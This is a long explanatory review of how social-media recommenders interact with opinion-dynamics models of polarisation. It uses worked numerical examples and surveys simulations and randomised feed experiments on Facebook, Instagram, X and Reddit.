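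The further users' opinions were from their friends', the more likely they were to shift towards them, but also the more likely they were to shift away. The balance most favoured shifts towards friends at intermediate distances, roughly as a model with attraction at short distances and repulsion at long ones would predict. Users on either side of the issue were most likely to become more extreme if their friends were on the same side, which fits reinforcement, or clearly on the opposite side, which fits repulsion. They were least likely to do so if their friends were moderate.

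However, Kozitsin shows that the results can also arise without any influence between friends. Users may change which accounts they follow because of news events, and Russia held a presidential election between the first two measurements. In *Linking theory and empirics* (Kozitsin, 2022), a model based on such data resembled the real population only after he added users' selectivity and a personalisation algorithm. An influence rule that fits individual changes may therefore not be enough to reproduce the overall distribution of opinions.

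Another problem is that comparing people with the average of their friends can make attraction look like repulsion. Suppose a user at 0.5 has one friend at 0.6 and another at 0.1, so the friends' average is 0.35. If the user reads only the first friend's post and moves to 0.55, they have moved towards the post but away from the average.

Thompson, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Social Influence with Unobserved Attention*, developed a method that estimates how sources influence a person's opinion without knowing which source the person attended to. It assumes that a person attends to one source at a time and often ignores it. They applied it to 15 datasets, including controlled experiments and online discussions, and compared averaging, bounded confidence, a rule with attraction and repulsion, and a flexible curve.

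Allowing for unobserved attention improved predictions on 14 of the 15 datasets, usually by far more than the choice of influence rule did. On more than half of the datasets, it also changed the conclusion about whether influence is proportional to distance. Many earlier findings for or against a particular rule may therefore depend on what researchers assumed about attention.

Thompson and colleagues assume that each available source is equally likely to get a person's attention. This limits how well their method applies to recommenders, because an engagement-ranked feed puts some posts at the top and leaves others out.

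### One exposure and years of use

For ordinary disagreements, the evidence favours a rule under which people usually keep their opinions and sometimes move slightly towards the source. It is unclear whether this attraction weakens with distance. It didn't in the first laboratory experiment, but it may have in the first Dutch study. Little evidence supports repulsion as a general response to distant opinions, although some partisan sources or moral language may trigger it. Bounded confidence is harder to judge, because a person who ignores a distant opinion might have ignored a similar one too. Reinforcement has some experimental support. Starnini and colleagues describe an experiment by Mäs and Flache in which exchanging arguments could explain polarisation without repulsion.

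It is hard to predict the effect of years of use from the response to one post or one month of posts, even when that response is measured well. In Levy's experiment, the gap in feelings between the parties changed by 0.58 points in two months. If the same change happened every two months, it would add up to about 7 points in two years. For comparison, this gap grew by an estimated 4 to 11 points in surveys in the United States from 1996 to 2016. If people adjusted once and then stopped, the change would stay at 0.58 points. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities.

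Other evidence on whether effects accumulate is mixed. In the experiments by Takács and colleagues, a second message from the same person had a weaker effect than the first, whereas the effect in the first Dutch study may have grown over a week. What people see also changes. Facebook showed Levy's participants substantially fewer posts from outlets they had newly subscribed to if those outlets were on the other side politically. All the participants in the Twitter and Facebook studies already used these platforms, so their "initial" opinions may have reflected years of exposure.

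Experiments like these also change what some people see while most of their friends' feeds stay the same. Suppose everyone's opinion settles at a weighted average, with 0.9 of the weight on their friends' opinions and 0.1 on their feed. If one person's feed shifts by 0.2, that person's opinion shifts by only 0.02, because most of the weight is on friends whose feeds haven't changed. The whole population eventually shifts by the full 0.2 if everyone's feed shifts by that amount, because their friends' opinions then move too.

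## Which assumptions break when a recommender chooses the contacts?

How a feed changes someone's opinion depends on which sources it shows and on how the person responds to each. For a single exposure, the expected change is:

E(Δxᵢ) = Σⱼ pᵢⱼ r(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here pᵢⱼ is the chance that the feed shows user i something from source j, and r is the influence-response function from the previous section. The chances add up to 1.

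Suppose α is 0.2 and γ is 1.25. These values are close to the estimates from the first Dutch study and put the repulsion threshold at a distance of 0.8. A user at 0.1 then moves by +0.0175 after a post from a source at 0.2, by +0.04 after one from a source at 0.5, and by −0.0225 after one from a source at 1.0. The table shows the expected shift under four feeds.

| Feed | Source at 0.2 | Source at 0.5 | Source at 1.0 | Expected shift |
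| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal shares | 33% | 33% | 33% | +0.012 |
| Mostly similar | 80% | 15% | 5% | +0.019 |
| Mostly moderate | 15% | 80% | 5% | +0.034 |
| Mostly opponents | 20% | 10% | 70% | −0.008 |

Every row uses the same user and response function, so the differences in the size and direction of the change come from the feed. The response function matters just as much. If people averaged their opinion with any source (γ = 0), the feed of opponents would move the user by +0.138, further than any other feed. Under bounded confidence with a threshold of 0.3, it would move the user by only +0.004. The evidence for repulsion is weak, so the last row shows a possible outcome rather than the usual one.

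Most opinion models fix in advance the chance that one user sees another's opinion, or make it depend on how similar their opinions are. A recommender that learns from engagement makes that chance depend on users' past behaviour, and several of the models' predictions then fail.

### Ranking by engagement instead of similarity

With a similarity filter, a user is less likely to see a source the further its opinion is from their own. An engagement-ranking system has no such rule. Suppose the user at 0.1 replies to 6% of posts from the source at 0.2, 2% from the source at 0.5, and 9% from the source at 1.0, whose posts make the user angry. If the feed shows the sources in proportion to these reply rates, 53% of the posts come from the source at 1.0, and the expected shift is −0.001. If the feed uses the squares of the rates, which favours the top of the ranking more strongly, that share is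 67% and the shift is −0.009.

Models in which opponents repel each other predict that personalisation reduces polarisation, but only if it hides opponents from each other. That assumption failed on Twitter, where the ranked timeline showed users more hostile political posts than a newest-first timeline did.

The prediction for reinforcement models can also reverse. In the simplified version of Baumann and colleagues' model, two camps lasted only if more than about 60% of people's contact was with their own side. A feed that drew people into arguments with opponents could push the share below that level, and one side would then absorb the other.

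A recommender affects bounded-confidence models less. Posts from beyond the confidence threshold have no influence, so a feed full of them mainly slows opinion change. People may still end up in different clusters than they otherwise would, because the order of encounters matters in these models. But the prediction that nobody moves beyond the original extremes holds no matter which members' posts the recommender shows. It would fail if the recommender could also show content more extreme than anyone's opinion.

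### Similar behaviour without similar opinions

Recommenders often match users whose histories look alike. For example, an admirer and a critic of a politician might each have replied to 8 posts about the politician and 2 about gardening, while a second admirer has replied to 10 posts, all about gardening. On cosine similarity, a standard measure that depends on the proportions in each history, the first admirer and the critic score 1, the maximum, while the two admirers score 0.24.

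A system that used only these counts would recommend the critic's favourite posts to the first admirer, because the counts reflect their shared interest but not their disagreement. Other data, such as likes or the accounts they follow, might separate them. The prediction that matching people by behaviour surrounds them with agreement therefore depends on which behaviour the system records.

In signed networks, a related problem arises when a recommender counts every reply as engagement, even an angry one. It can then treat a hostile link as a friendly one and show two foes more of each other's posts. In the earlier triangle, A is friends with both B and C, who are foes. Under the repelling rule, B and C's opinions move apart once the strength of the hostile link exceeds half that of the friendships. If the friendships have a strength of 0.2 and the hostile link 0.08, the gap between B and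 C shrinks by 4% a step. If the feed then shows them each other's posts 50% more often, without changing the sign of any link, the effective strength of the hostile link rises to 0.12 and the gap grows by 4% a step.

Under the opposing rule, the same change affects only how fast opinions settle, as long as influence stays mutual and the feed doesn't remove any link completely. Altafini's prediction about balanced and unbalanced networks therefore still holds after a moderate change in exposure, but the corresponding prediction for the repelling rule doesn't.

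### One sender and many receivers

In Deffuant's model, two people meet and both change their opinions, whereas on social media one person posts to many readers and may never learn who they are. In *Communication in Online Social Networks Fosters Cultural Isolation*, Keijzer, Mäs and Flache (2018) used Axelrod's model to study what happens when a sender reaches many contacts at once. In Axelrod's model, people hold positions on several issues, copy one another's positions, and can't influence anyone with whom they have nothing in common.

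A simplified version of an example that Keijzer and Mäs give shows why this matters. Four people each answer yes or no to three questions:

- The sender answers yes, yes, yes.
- Two others both answer no, yes, yes.
- An outsider answers no, no, no.

The outsider has nothing in common with the sender but agrees with the other two on the first question. The sender then argues for yes on that question. In a private conversation, only one of the other two can change their answer. The one who doesn't hear the message still agrees with the outsider, so the outsider can still influence the group. If the sender broadcasts the message and both listeners change their answers, the outsider has nothing in common with anyone and is permanently isolated.

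A broadcast reaches all its listeners at once, without the gaps between private conversations in which someone else could pull a listener back. This helps to explain the extra fragmentation mentioned earlier. Keijzer and colleagues found that broadcasting also left more individuals and groups cut off from their contacts, so models built on one-to-one encounters may underestimate fragmentation on a platform where people broadcast.

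Keijzer and Mäs then varied the strength of homophily in simulations of 100 people, each with eight neighbours and positions on five issues. Stronger homophily increased the extra disagreement from broadcasting, until the population was so fragmented that disagreement could hardly rise further. They describe this as an effect of personalisation. But in their equations, homophily changes the chance that a receiver adopts a position, so the result could equally describe people who are less open to persuasion.

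One-way influence can also make a population more spread out on average, even when people only move towards the opinions they encounter. Sîrbu and colleagues proved that in Deffuant's model, where influence is mutual, the total distance between all pairs of people falls whenever two of them influence each other. Suppose ten people are at 0.5 and a celebrity is at 0, so the total distance is 5. If one of the ten meets the celebrity and both move to 0.25, the total falls to 4.5. If only the fan moves to 0.25, the total rises to 7, because the fan is now 0.25 away from each of the other nine.

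### Attention that follows popularity

Recommenders also favour posts and accounts that are already popular. *Popularity-driven interactions in multilayer bounded-confidence opinion dynamics* (De Bruyn and Rocha, 2026) adds this preference to a bounded-confidence model with one-way influence. Each simulated population has 1,000 people with about ten friends each, and about half the people are active at each step. An active person encounters either a friend or, with a set probability, somebody from an "explore" layer that covers the whole population, much like a discovery page. If their opinions are within the threshold ε of each other, the active person's opinion moves halfway towards the other person's.

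When the explore layer picked people at random, it reduced the number of opinion clusters, especially in networks where a person's friends tend to know one another. A small amount of exploring produced most of this effect. This fits the usual expectation that contact outside one's own circle mixes a population.

De Bruyn and Rocha then made each person's chance of appearing in the explore layer proportional to their popularity. Each appearance adds 1 to that popularity. In the main simulations, one person per step, also chosen with probability proportional to popularity, goes viral and gains a large popularity bonus. Popularity from appearances alone hardly changed the number of clusters. With large viral bonuses, attention concentrated on a few people, and some populations that would otherwise have reached consensus ended up in two camps.

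Popular people attract those within range, and everyone else can form a separate group. With ε = 0.45, one of the values where this happened, a popular person whose opinion is 0.5 is within range of everyone between 0.05 and 0.95. If the popular person is at 0.2, everyone above 0.65 is out of range, which is 35% of an evenly spread population. The popular person is rarely pulled towards the middle, because being seen by others doesn't change their opinion.

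The effect required very unequal popularity. When half of all encounters took place in the explore layer and the viral bonus was 800, ordinary appearances added about 250 points per step across the whole population. A single viral event therefore added more than three times as much as all ordinary appearances combined, and the first person to go viral would hold roughly two fifths of all popularity after one step. Real attention is also very unequal, but De Bruyn and Rocha didn't calibrate these values to a platform.

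Davidson and Ye found that giving popularity more weight reduced polarisation, but in their model the content that went viral was nearly always neutral. In De Bruyn and Rocha's simulation, popularity builds up for 500 steps before opinions start to change and is unrelated to opinion, so a popular person can be anywhere on the opinion scale. We can't predict how a recommender's preference for popular content will affect polarisation unless we know which opinions tend to become popular.

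### Relationships that change with the feed

Signed-network models usually treat friendship and hostility as fixed. But in Levy's Facebook experiment, changing people's news exposure slightly altered how they felt about the opposing party.

*Modeling the emergence of affective polarization in the social media society* (Törnberg, Andersson and colleagues, 2021) models such feelings directly. Each person has a social identity, such as a party, held with a strength between 0.05 and 0.95. Contact with someone who shares that identity gives positive feedback, which strengthens it, and contact with anyone else gives negative feedback, which weakens it. The size of the feedback is the product of the two people's strengths. Some contacts are neighbours, whom people can't choose. People choose their other contacts, who can live anywhere, on the basis of shared identity.

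Suppose everyone has an identity strength of 0.5, so each similar contact contributes +0.25 and each different one −0.25. Someone with one similar neighbour and three different ones receives total feedback of −0.5, and their identity weakens. Adding four similar contacts online raises the total to +0.5, and their identity strengthens. Encounters with the different neighbours then become more hostile, even though the neighbours haven't changed. The negative feedback between two different people is only 0.0025 when both have strengths of 0.05, but 0.90 when both have strengths of 0.95.

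Törnberg and colleagues found two stable states, one with weak identities and mixed contacts and another with strong identities and uniform groups. Once a population had moved into the second state, it didn't readily return to the first when similar people became harder to find again. A fixed-sign model leaves out this path to hostility and can't show whether the hostility would outlast the feed that caused it. If the real process is similar, changing the feed of an already divided population might have little effect, even if an earlier feed had helped to divide it.

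Follow links can also change with exposure. In the model in *Can Few Lines of Code Change Society?* (Chavalarias, Bouchaud and Panahi, 2023), a feed can break a link between two people who barely disagree by showing one of them to the other too often. Users keep a running total of their disagreement with each account they follow. Each day they add the difference of opinion for every message they read from that account, then multiply the total by a discount factor. They unfollow the account when the total exceeds a limit. Some of the simulations used a discount factor of 0.9 and a limit of 0.5. With these values, if a user reads one message a day from someone whose opinion is 0.05 away, the total levels off at 0.45 and the link survives. With two messages a day, the user unfollows on the eighth day.

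### Polarisation from wider contact

All the failures so far concern contact between people who disagree on a single issue. Petter Törnberg's *How digital media drive affective polarization through partisan sorting* (2022) models how disagreements on different issues line up. In a sorted population, if you know someone's party, you can infer their views on guns, their religion and perhaps what car they drive. Sorting can increase without anyone's position on any issue becoming more extreme.

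In this model, people who interact locally end up with a patchwork of differences that cut across party lines. In the University of Amsterdam's *Social media polarize politics for a different reason than you might think* (2022), Törnberg gives the example of a Republican from Mississippi who may have more in common with a Democrat from Mississippi than with a Republican from Texas. When digital media bring people into contact outside their local area, the differences come to align with party.

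This can happen even when people only ever become more alike. In a simplified example, two towns of equal size each have as many Republicans as Democrats. People copy their neighbours, and everyone in one town hunts while nobody in the other does, so half of each party hunts. If people instead copy members of their own party from either town, each party settles on one habit. If the Republicans all take up hunting and the Democrats all give it up, half of the population still hunts, but hunting now reveals a person's party. Both parties might also settle on the same habit by chance. If there were ten such habits, and each had an even chance of dividing the parties, the parties would differ on about five.

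The bipolarisation index for hunting is the same before and after because it measures one issue at a time. A model with one opinion per person would not show the change, and it would also mispredict the effect of wider contact. In De Bruyn and Rocha's simulation, random contact outside the local network reduces fragmentation, while in Törnberg's model wider contact produces the division.

The illustration still needs a kind of homophily. If people copied anyone in the country regardless of party, each habit would eventually spread to everyone or die out, and the parties wouldn't differ. So the argument assumes that party affects whom people meet or whom they copy, even though it doesn't assume that people are isolated from opposing views. Whether a recommender strengthens that effect depends on what it optimises. One that connects people across regions by shared hobbies might counteract sorting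 if the hobbies aren't already associated with a party.

### A recommender that predicts retweets

The model by Chavalarias and colleagues (journal version 2024, *Can a Single Line of Code Change Society?*) is closer to a real engagement-ranking system than most. They used tweets about French politics from autumn 2021 to estimate users' opinions, how often users posted and retweeted, and how far their opinions moved after a retweet. In the simulation, a machine-learning system predicts which messages from followed accounts a user will retweet and ranks them accordingly. Simulated users are also more likely to stop and read negative messages, to a degree estimated from the data.

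Chavalarias and colleagues compared a chronological feed with three versions of the recommender:

- One knew only whether a message was negative and how much negative content the user had retweeted.
- Another knew only about popularity and past contact: how often people retweeted the message and its author, and how often this user had retweeted that author.
- The third had both kinds of information.

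The first simulation covered one month on the real network. The negativity-based recommender showed users 26% more negative content than the chronological feed did, but it didn't increase the fragmentation of opinions. The two versions with popularity data did increase fragmentation, making opinions more uniform within clusters and moving the clusters further apart.

A feed can therefore become more hostile without dividing opinions further, and a model that tracks only opinions would miss the added hostility. The popularity result also supports an older prediction. The best predictor of a retweet was how often the user had retweeted that author before. People mostly retweet those they agree with, so the system ended up favouring similar opinions without ever comparing them.

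The division was clearer when Chavalarias and colleagues started 25,000 users on an artificial network not already shaped by years of Twitter's recommendations. After two simulated months, the algorithmic feeds had produced more separate communities and more fragmented opinions than the chronological feed. Users who posted only negative messages were more than twice as common among the most retweeted 1% as in the whole population. They were over-represented under the chronological feed too, because readers themselves preferred negative messages.

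Chavalarias and colleagues conclude that maximising engagement "necessarily" has these effects. In the model, the extra negativity appears as soon as users have any bias towards negative messages, and its size hardly depends on how strong the bias is. But the conclusion about opinions depends on two simplifications. The model counts reading and retweeting as engagement, but not angry replies. And opinions change only when someone retweets a message, so infuriating posts from opponents can fill a user's feed without pushing the user's opinion further from theirs. The model also places French political camps around a circle, which has no ends, so it can show camps separating but not people becoming more extreme.

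### Segregation with a very simple feed

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, replaced the influence formula with GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024. They created 500 simulated users with profiles from a US election survey and had the model decide what each user would post and repost and whom they would follow. Each feed contained five posts from accounts the user followed and five popular posts from accounts the user didn't follow, without matching users by opinion.

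After 10,000 steps, the users had sorted themselves by party. The average E-I index, which is the share of links between parties minus the share within them, was −0.84, so about 92% of links were within a party. The most followed 10% of users had 75–80% of all followers. More partisan users had slightly more followers, with a correlation of 0.11. The general pattern was the same with two other language models.

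Half of each feed consisted of posts selected for their popularity, so Larooij and Törnberg overstate their result when they say that this happened without recommendation algorithms or engagement optimisation. A better test is their chronological version, in which the posts from strangers were the newest ones. It made attention much more equal, lowering the Gini coefficient for followers from 0.83 to 0.51 (0 would mean that everyone had the same number). But it didn't reduce segregation by party, and it strengthened the link between partisanship and popularity. Showing users more posts from the other party had little effect on any of the study's measures. Promoting posts that software rated as empathetic or well reasoned reduced segregation the most, but about 87% of links were still within a party.

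If real users behave like this, removing the recommender wouldn't remove the homophily in a follow network. However, the simulation measured who follows whom but not whether anyone's opinions changed, so it shows segregation rather than bipolarisation.

It is also hard to know why the simulated users preferred their own party. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about how partisans behave, and they may portray Republicans and Democrats as more partisan than they are on average. Hiding users' biographies barely reduced the segregation, so biographies can't have been the only cue to a user's party. Posts could have been another. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) gives some support to the general method. In simulations with 13,835 agents, adding verified news to feeds increased engagement with news, and the direction of the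 effect agreed well with a comparable study of people. But engagement with news may be easier to simulate accurately than users' choices about whom to follow.

### When homophily is still a good summary

A defender of the simpler models could accept all of this and reply that the cause of homophily doesn't matter. If people mostly encounter opinions similar to their own, a model that assumes this may predict the right outcome, whether the similarity comes from friendship, clicks or a ranking formula. Luan and colleagues take roughly this view when they call the ranges of contact they measured "effective".

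This defence works best when engagement mostly expresses approval. In Chavalarias and colleagues' data, the chance of a retweet fell roughly exponentially as the difference of opinion, d, grew. Suppose that chance is proportional to exp(−d/0.2) for the user at 0.1, and the feed shows the three sources in the same proportions. Their shares are then 81%, 18% and 1%, close to those in the "mostly similar" feed, and the expected shift is +0.021 instead of +0.019. A similarity filter therefore approximates this recommender well, but it would be a poor approximation of one trained on the same user's replies if many of them were angry.

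The effect of a feed also depends on how people respond to disagreement. Under plain averaging, people move in proportion to the difference of opinion, so the average position of the posts they see is enough to predict the expected shift, but under other rules it is not enough. Suppose the user at 0.1 could receive either of two feeds, both with an average position of 0.5. One shows only the source at 0.5. The other takes 62.5% of its posts from the source at 0.2 and the rest from the source at 1.0. Averaging predicts a shift of +0.08 for both. With γ = 1.25, the shifts are +0.04 and +0.0025, a sixteenfold difference between feeds that look equally homophilous on average. A modeller who expects attraction to weaken or reverse with distance therefore needs the full distribution of positions people see, including the rare distant posts.

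Contact data seldom provide this. Luan and colleagues counted everyone a user had replied to or followed, however often the contact occurred, and replies don't show which posts a user read without answering. Luan and colleagues suggest that platforms could reduce polarisation by showing people content near the edge of their current range, where it might persuade them without provoking rejection. This would make sense only if people are open to everyone they engage with, but some replies are hostile.

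The defence is weakest when a model is used to predict what a different recommender would do. Suppose 80% of the posts someone sees come from their own side. If that is because they follow mostly like-minded accounts and read everything those accounts post, a new ranking formula can't change the mix much. If they follow both sides equally and the ranking favours their own, a new formula could bring the share down to 50%. A model that assumes the 80% fits both cases equally well. To predict the effect of changing the feed, it would need to represent which posts were available to each person and how the system chose among them.

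## What happened when real feeds were changed?

Several research teams have run experiments that randomly assigned some users an altered feed. The groups start out alike, so any later difference in their political attitudes comes from the feed or from chance, and researchers can estimate how large a difference chance could produce. The experiments changed different features of the feed, including how many posts came from like-minded sources, how hostile the posts were, and whether an algorithm ranked them.

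### Fewer posts from like-minded sources

The closest test of the filter-bubble models took place on Facebook from 24 September to 23 December 2020, around the US presidential election. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, studied 23,377 adult US users. Facebook changed the feeds of a random half of them, ranking posts lower if they came from friends, pages or groups that shared the user's political leaning, regardless of topic.

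Reinforcement models predict that these users will become less extreme, models in which opponents repel each other predict that they will become more extreme, and bounded-confidence models predict little change.

| Source of the posts users saw | Usual feed | Altered feed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Like-minded | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| Other side | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| Neither | 25.6% | 35.9% |

Surveys after the election found no significant difference between the groups on any of eight main outcomes, including affective polarisation, ideological extremity and positions on issues. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero, and Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on all eight outcomes. They also looked for effects in subgroups, such as people with stronger views or less political knowledge, and none of the 272 estimates was significant.

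But the change in political content was small. On a typical day, users with the usual feed saw 143 posts from like-minded sources, and users with the altered feed saw 92. About 7% of what the median Facebook user sees is political. If the same share of these posts was political, the altered feed removed three or four like-minded political posts a day and added about one from the other side.

In the simplified version of Baumann and colleagues' reinforcement model, the effect of altering the feed depends heavily on how much of the political influence on a user comes from Facebook. Excluding posts from sources on neither side, the user's own side supplied 72% of posts in the usual feed and 56% in the altered one. With the settings used earlier (K and α both 3), two camps with 72% of their contact inside the camp settle at 1.33 and −1.33. If Facebook were a user's only source of political influence,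 the altered feed would move that user from 1.33 to 0.39, a change the surveys would almost certainly have detected. If Facebook supplied a twentieth of the influence and everything else stayed the same, the user would move only to 1.28. That is about 0.04 standard deviations in a population made up of two such camps, well within the range the experiment can't rule out.

The null result therefore counts against models in which the feed is most of a person's political world, but not against reinforcement as such.

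The altered feed also led users to engage with a larger share of the like-minded posts they still saw and a smaller share of the posts from the other side. A recommender retrained on those reactions would probably have brought many of the like-minded posts back. The experiment kept demoting them, so it shows the effect of different exposure with part of the feedback loop blocked.

### Feeds without ranking

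The same collaboration between academics and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, also tested a feed without personalised ranking. In an experiment published in *Science* in 2023, Guess and colleagues showed a random group of users the newest posts first. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part over three months in autumn 2020.

According to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), users with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook they also saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Their issue and affective polarisation didn't change significantly.

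This tests the models less precisely because many things changed together. In a reinforcement model, for example, more political content could make people more extreme while more moderate sources made them less so. No detectable change might mean that neither had an effect or that the two cancelled out.

Two related experiments also found no detectable effect on polarisation. One removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds for three months. Users saw much less political news and ended up knowing less about the news. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 US Election* (Allcott and colleagues, 2025) reports the other, which removed political advertisements for six weeks before the election for random subsets of 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users.

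### Was Facebook's algorithm normal at the time?

These were the first large experiments of their kind, and for a year many people took them as strong evidence that ranking doesn't polarise. Then Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta had made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's feed around the election, to limit misinformation about voter fraud. The changes began around the start of November, according to University College Dublin, where one of the critics works. The experiment by Guess and colleagues was then about halfway through, and their article didn't mention the changes.

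*Science* printed the criticism with its own editorial, "Context matters in social media". According to a Wall Street Journal report reproduced in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, the critics argued that the original article may have overstated the case that the algorithm was not to blame. Meta replied that it had been forthcoming, according to Courthouse News. A later critique, *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, objects that none of the collaboration's original publications explicitly mentioned the measures.

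The problem is most serious for the comparison with a chronological feed. The emergency changes probably made the ranked feed less inflammatory than usual, which may have narrowed the difference between the two groups. The experiment still shows that replacing the algorithm Facebook was using that autumn made no detectable difference to attitudes, but it is weaker evidence about the algorithm Facebook used in ordinary months.

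In Nyhan and colleagues' experiment, both groups had a ranked feed, and the difference in like-minded content stayed fairly stable. The emergency changes could still have weakened the result, because like-minded posts may matter less when the most inflammatory ones are missing.

### Adding slant or hostility

Nyhan and colleagues chose to reduce like-minded content rather than increase it, partly for ethical reasons. They warn that an increase might have a larger effect than a reduction of the same size.

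One study, *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), did add slant to recommendations, on a YouTube-style video site. The slanted recommendations had little effect on opinions. The study is by a different Liu and colleagues from those who combined signed links with bounded confidence. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, group it with laboratory studies on simulated platforms, whose results may not carry over to everyday use. A short exposure is also a weak test of models like that of Rossi and colleagues, where opinions drift over many recommendations.

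Hostile content had a clearer effect. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X in July and August 2024. *Science* published a later version in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

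Participants installed a browser extension that could reorder their feed before they saw it. A language model checked political posts for eight features, including animosity towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. The researchers targeted posts with at least four of them, which made up about 11% of the average feed. After three days with a normal feed, participants spent seven days in one of two experiments:

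- **Less hostility (727 people).** The extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for half the participants, who then saw 91% fewer of them than the others did.
- **More hostility (529 people).** The extension added hostile posts that fitted the participant's own politics, again for half of them. They saw 23% more hostile posts than the others did.

The next day, participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who had seen less hostility were 2.11 degrees warmer than their comparison group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who had seen more were 2.48 degrees colder than theirs (0.17 to 4.79). Both intervals come close to zero, but chance is a less likely explanation because two experiments on separate groups of people found opposite effects from opposite changes.

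Oddly, a 91% cut and a 23% increase had effects of about the same size. The added posts always suited the participant's side, which may have strengthened their effect, but the intervals are wide enough that the true effects could differ greatly.

The feeds also changed how angry and sad people felt while scrolling, by about 4 to 5 points out of 100. These effects were no longer detectable in the final survey. Nobody knows how long the change in feelings towards the other party lasted, because the researchers didn't survey participants after that.

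### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Most experiments on ranking take an algorithm away from people who already have one. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also tested giving the algorithm to people who weren't using it. This was possible because X let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed in summer 2023, and about a quarter of the participants were using the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The 4,965 people who completed the study were all US users.

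Of the 1,206 people who had started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic feed ended up more conservative than those who stayed. The difference was 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21) on an index of views about policy priorities, the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. For example, 25% of those who switched considered the investigations unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed.

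Switching the algorithm off didn't reverse this. Among the 3,759 people who had started on the algorithmic feed, the difference on the same index was 0.02 standard deviations and could easily be due to chance. The estimate is precise enough to rule out an opposite effect of 0.12 standard deviations. Neither switch affected a combined measure of partisanship and affective polarisation.

The researchers' explanation is that the algorithm had changed whom people followed. Compared with the chronological feed, it showed more posts by political activists, fewer by news organisations and slightly more conservative posts (17% against 15%). People who switched to it began to follow more conservative activists. If they had then gone back to a chronological feed, it would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Turning the algorithm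 off therefore doesn't remove all of its influence, because users still follow accounts they added while it was on.

This could also explain why switching people to the chronological feed had no detectable effect on Facebook, where everyone had already used the ranked feed. Gauthier and colleagues point out that an earlier experiment, in 2018, did reduce polarisation by having people leave Facebook altogether, which also cut them off from the accounts they followed.

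Another possible explanation is that people who had chosen the chronological feed differ from other users in ways that make them respond differently to the algorithm. The results hold when the researchers adjust for age, education and other measured characteristics, but they can't adjust for unmeasured traits such as a wish for control.

The experiment also offers a hint about the influence rule. The algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts from 5.4% to 9.3% for Democrats, and from 52.4% to 54.2% for Republicans and independents. Democrats' feeds changed more, but their views hardly moved, and the overall shift came from Republicans and independents. Averaging would predict a larger shift among Democrats, while bounded confidence and biased assimilation predict roughly what happened. Democrats also showed no sign of recoiling from the extra conservative posts. However, the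 sample is too small to compare the parties reliably, and the algorithm changed more than the share of conservative posts.

### Five alternative rankings

The largest test of alternative rankings so far is the one by Stray and colleagues, who altered Facebook, X and Reddit feeds at the same time. It ran from September 2024 to February 2025 and included 9,386 US users, who saw either the platforms' normal ranking or one of five alternatives through a browser extension:

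- The first moved up "bridging" posts and comments, which show qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning.
- The second did the same and also moved down insults, moral outrage and similar content.
- The third replaced political posts with ones that contradict stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans.
- The fourth replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected supporters of both parties to value.
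- The fifth added news from 95 credible outlets with varied political leanings.

Averaged over all five, the alternatives reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other shrank by about 1.5 degrees out of 100, as people felt warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own. All five estimates were reductions, but only those for the second alternative (0.042 standard deviations) and the added news (0.044) were individually significant.

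The evidence for the average effect is modest. The effect passed the usual 5% threshold for significance, but it was for one of ten main outcomes, and testing ten outcomes at that threshold produces a false positive fairly often. Empathy with the other side and support for partisan violence, the two most closely related outcomes, showed no significant change. However, the extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants who also used their phones still saw the normal feed there, which probably made the measured effect smaller.

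With the alternative rankings, people spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X. They also reported slightly worse experiences, mainly because of the added news and the posts that contradicted stereotypes. If a platform ranks posts purely to maximise time spent, we would expect any other ranking to reduce it, so the increase on X suggests that a platform can make its feed less polarising without losing its audience.

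Another 2026 experiment found no such benefit. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* tested redesigned feeds for eight weeks. Exploratory analyses showed small, non-significant rises in political sectarianism, a concept close to affective polarisation, and no detectable change in how extreme people's views on issues were.

### Similarity, hostility and slant

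The results fit together better when they are separated by the kind of change made to the feed and the kind of outcome measured. They look contradictory if the only question is whether "the algorithm" polarises people.

| Change to the feed | Issue opinions | Affective polarisation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer like-minded sources (Nyhan and colleagues) | No detectable change | No detectable change |
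| Newest first on Facebook and Instagram (Guess and colleagues) | No significant change | No significant change |
| Less hostility (Piccardi and colleagues) | Not a main outcome | Other party rated 2.1 degrees warmer |
| More hostility (Piccardi and colleagues) | Not a main outcome | Other party rated 2.5 degrees colder |
| X's algorithm switched on (Gauthier and colleagues) | 0.12 standard deviations more conservative | No detectable change |
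| X's algorithm switched off (Gauthier and colleagues) | No detectable change | No detectable change |
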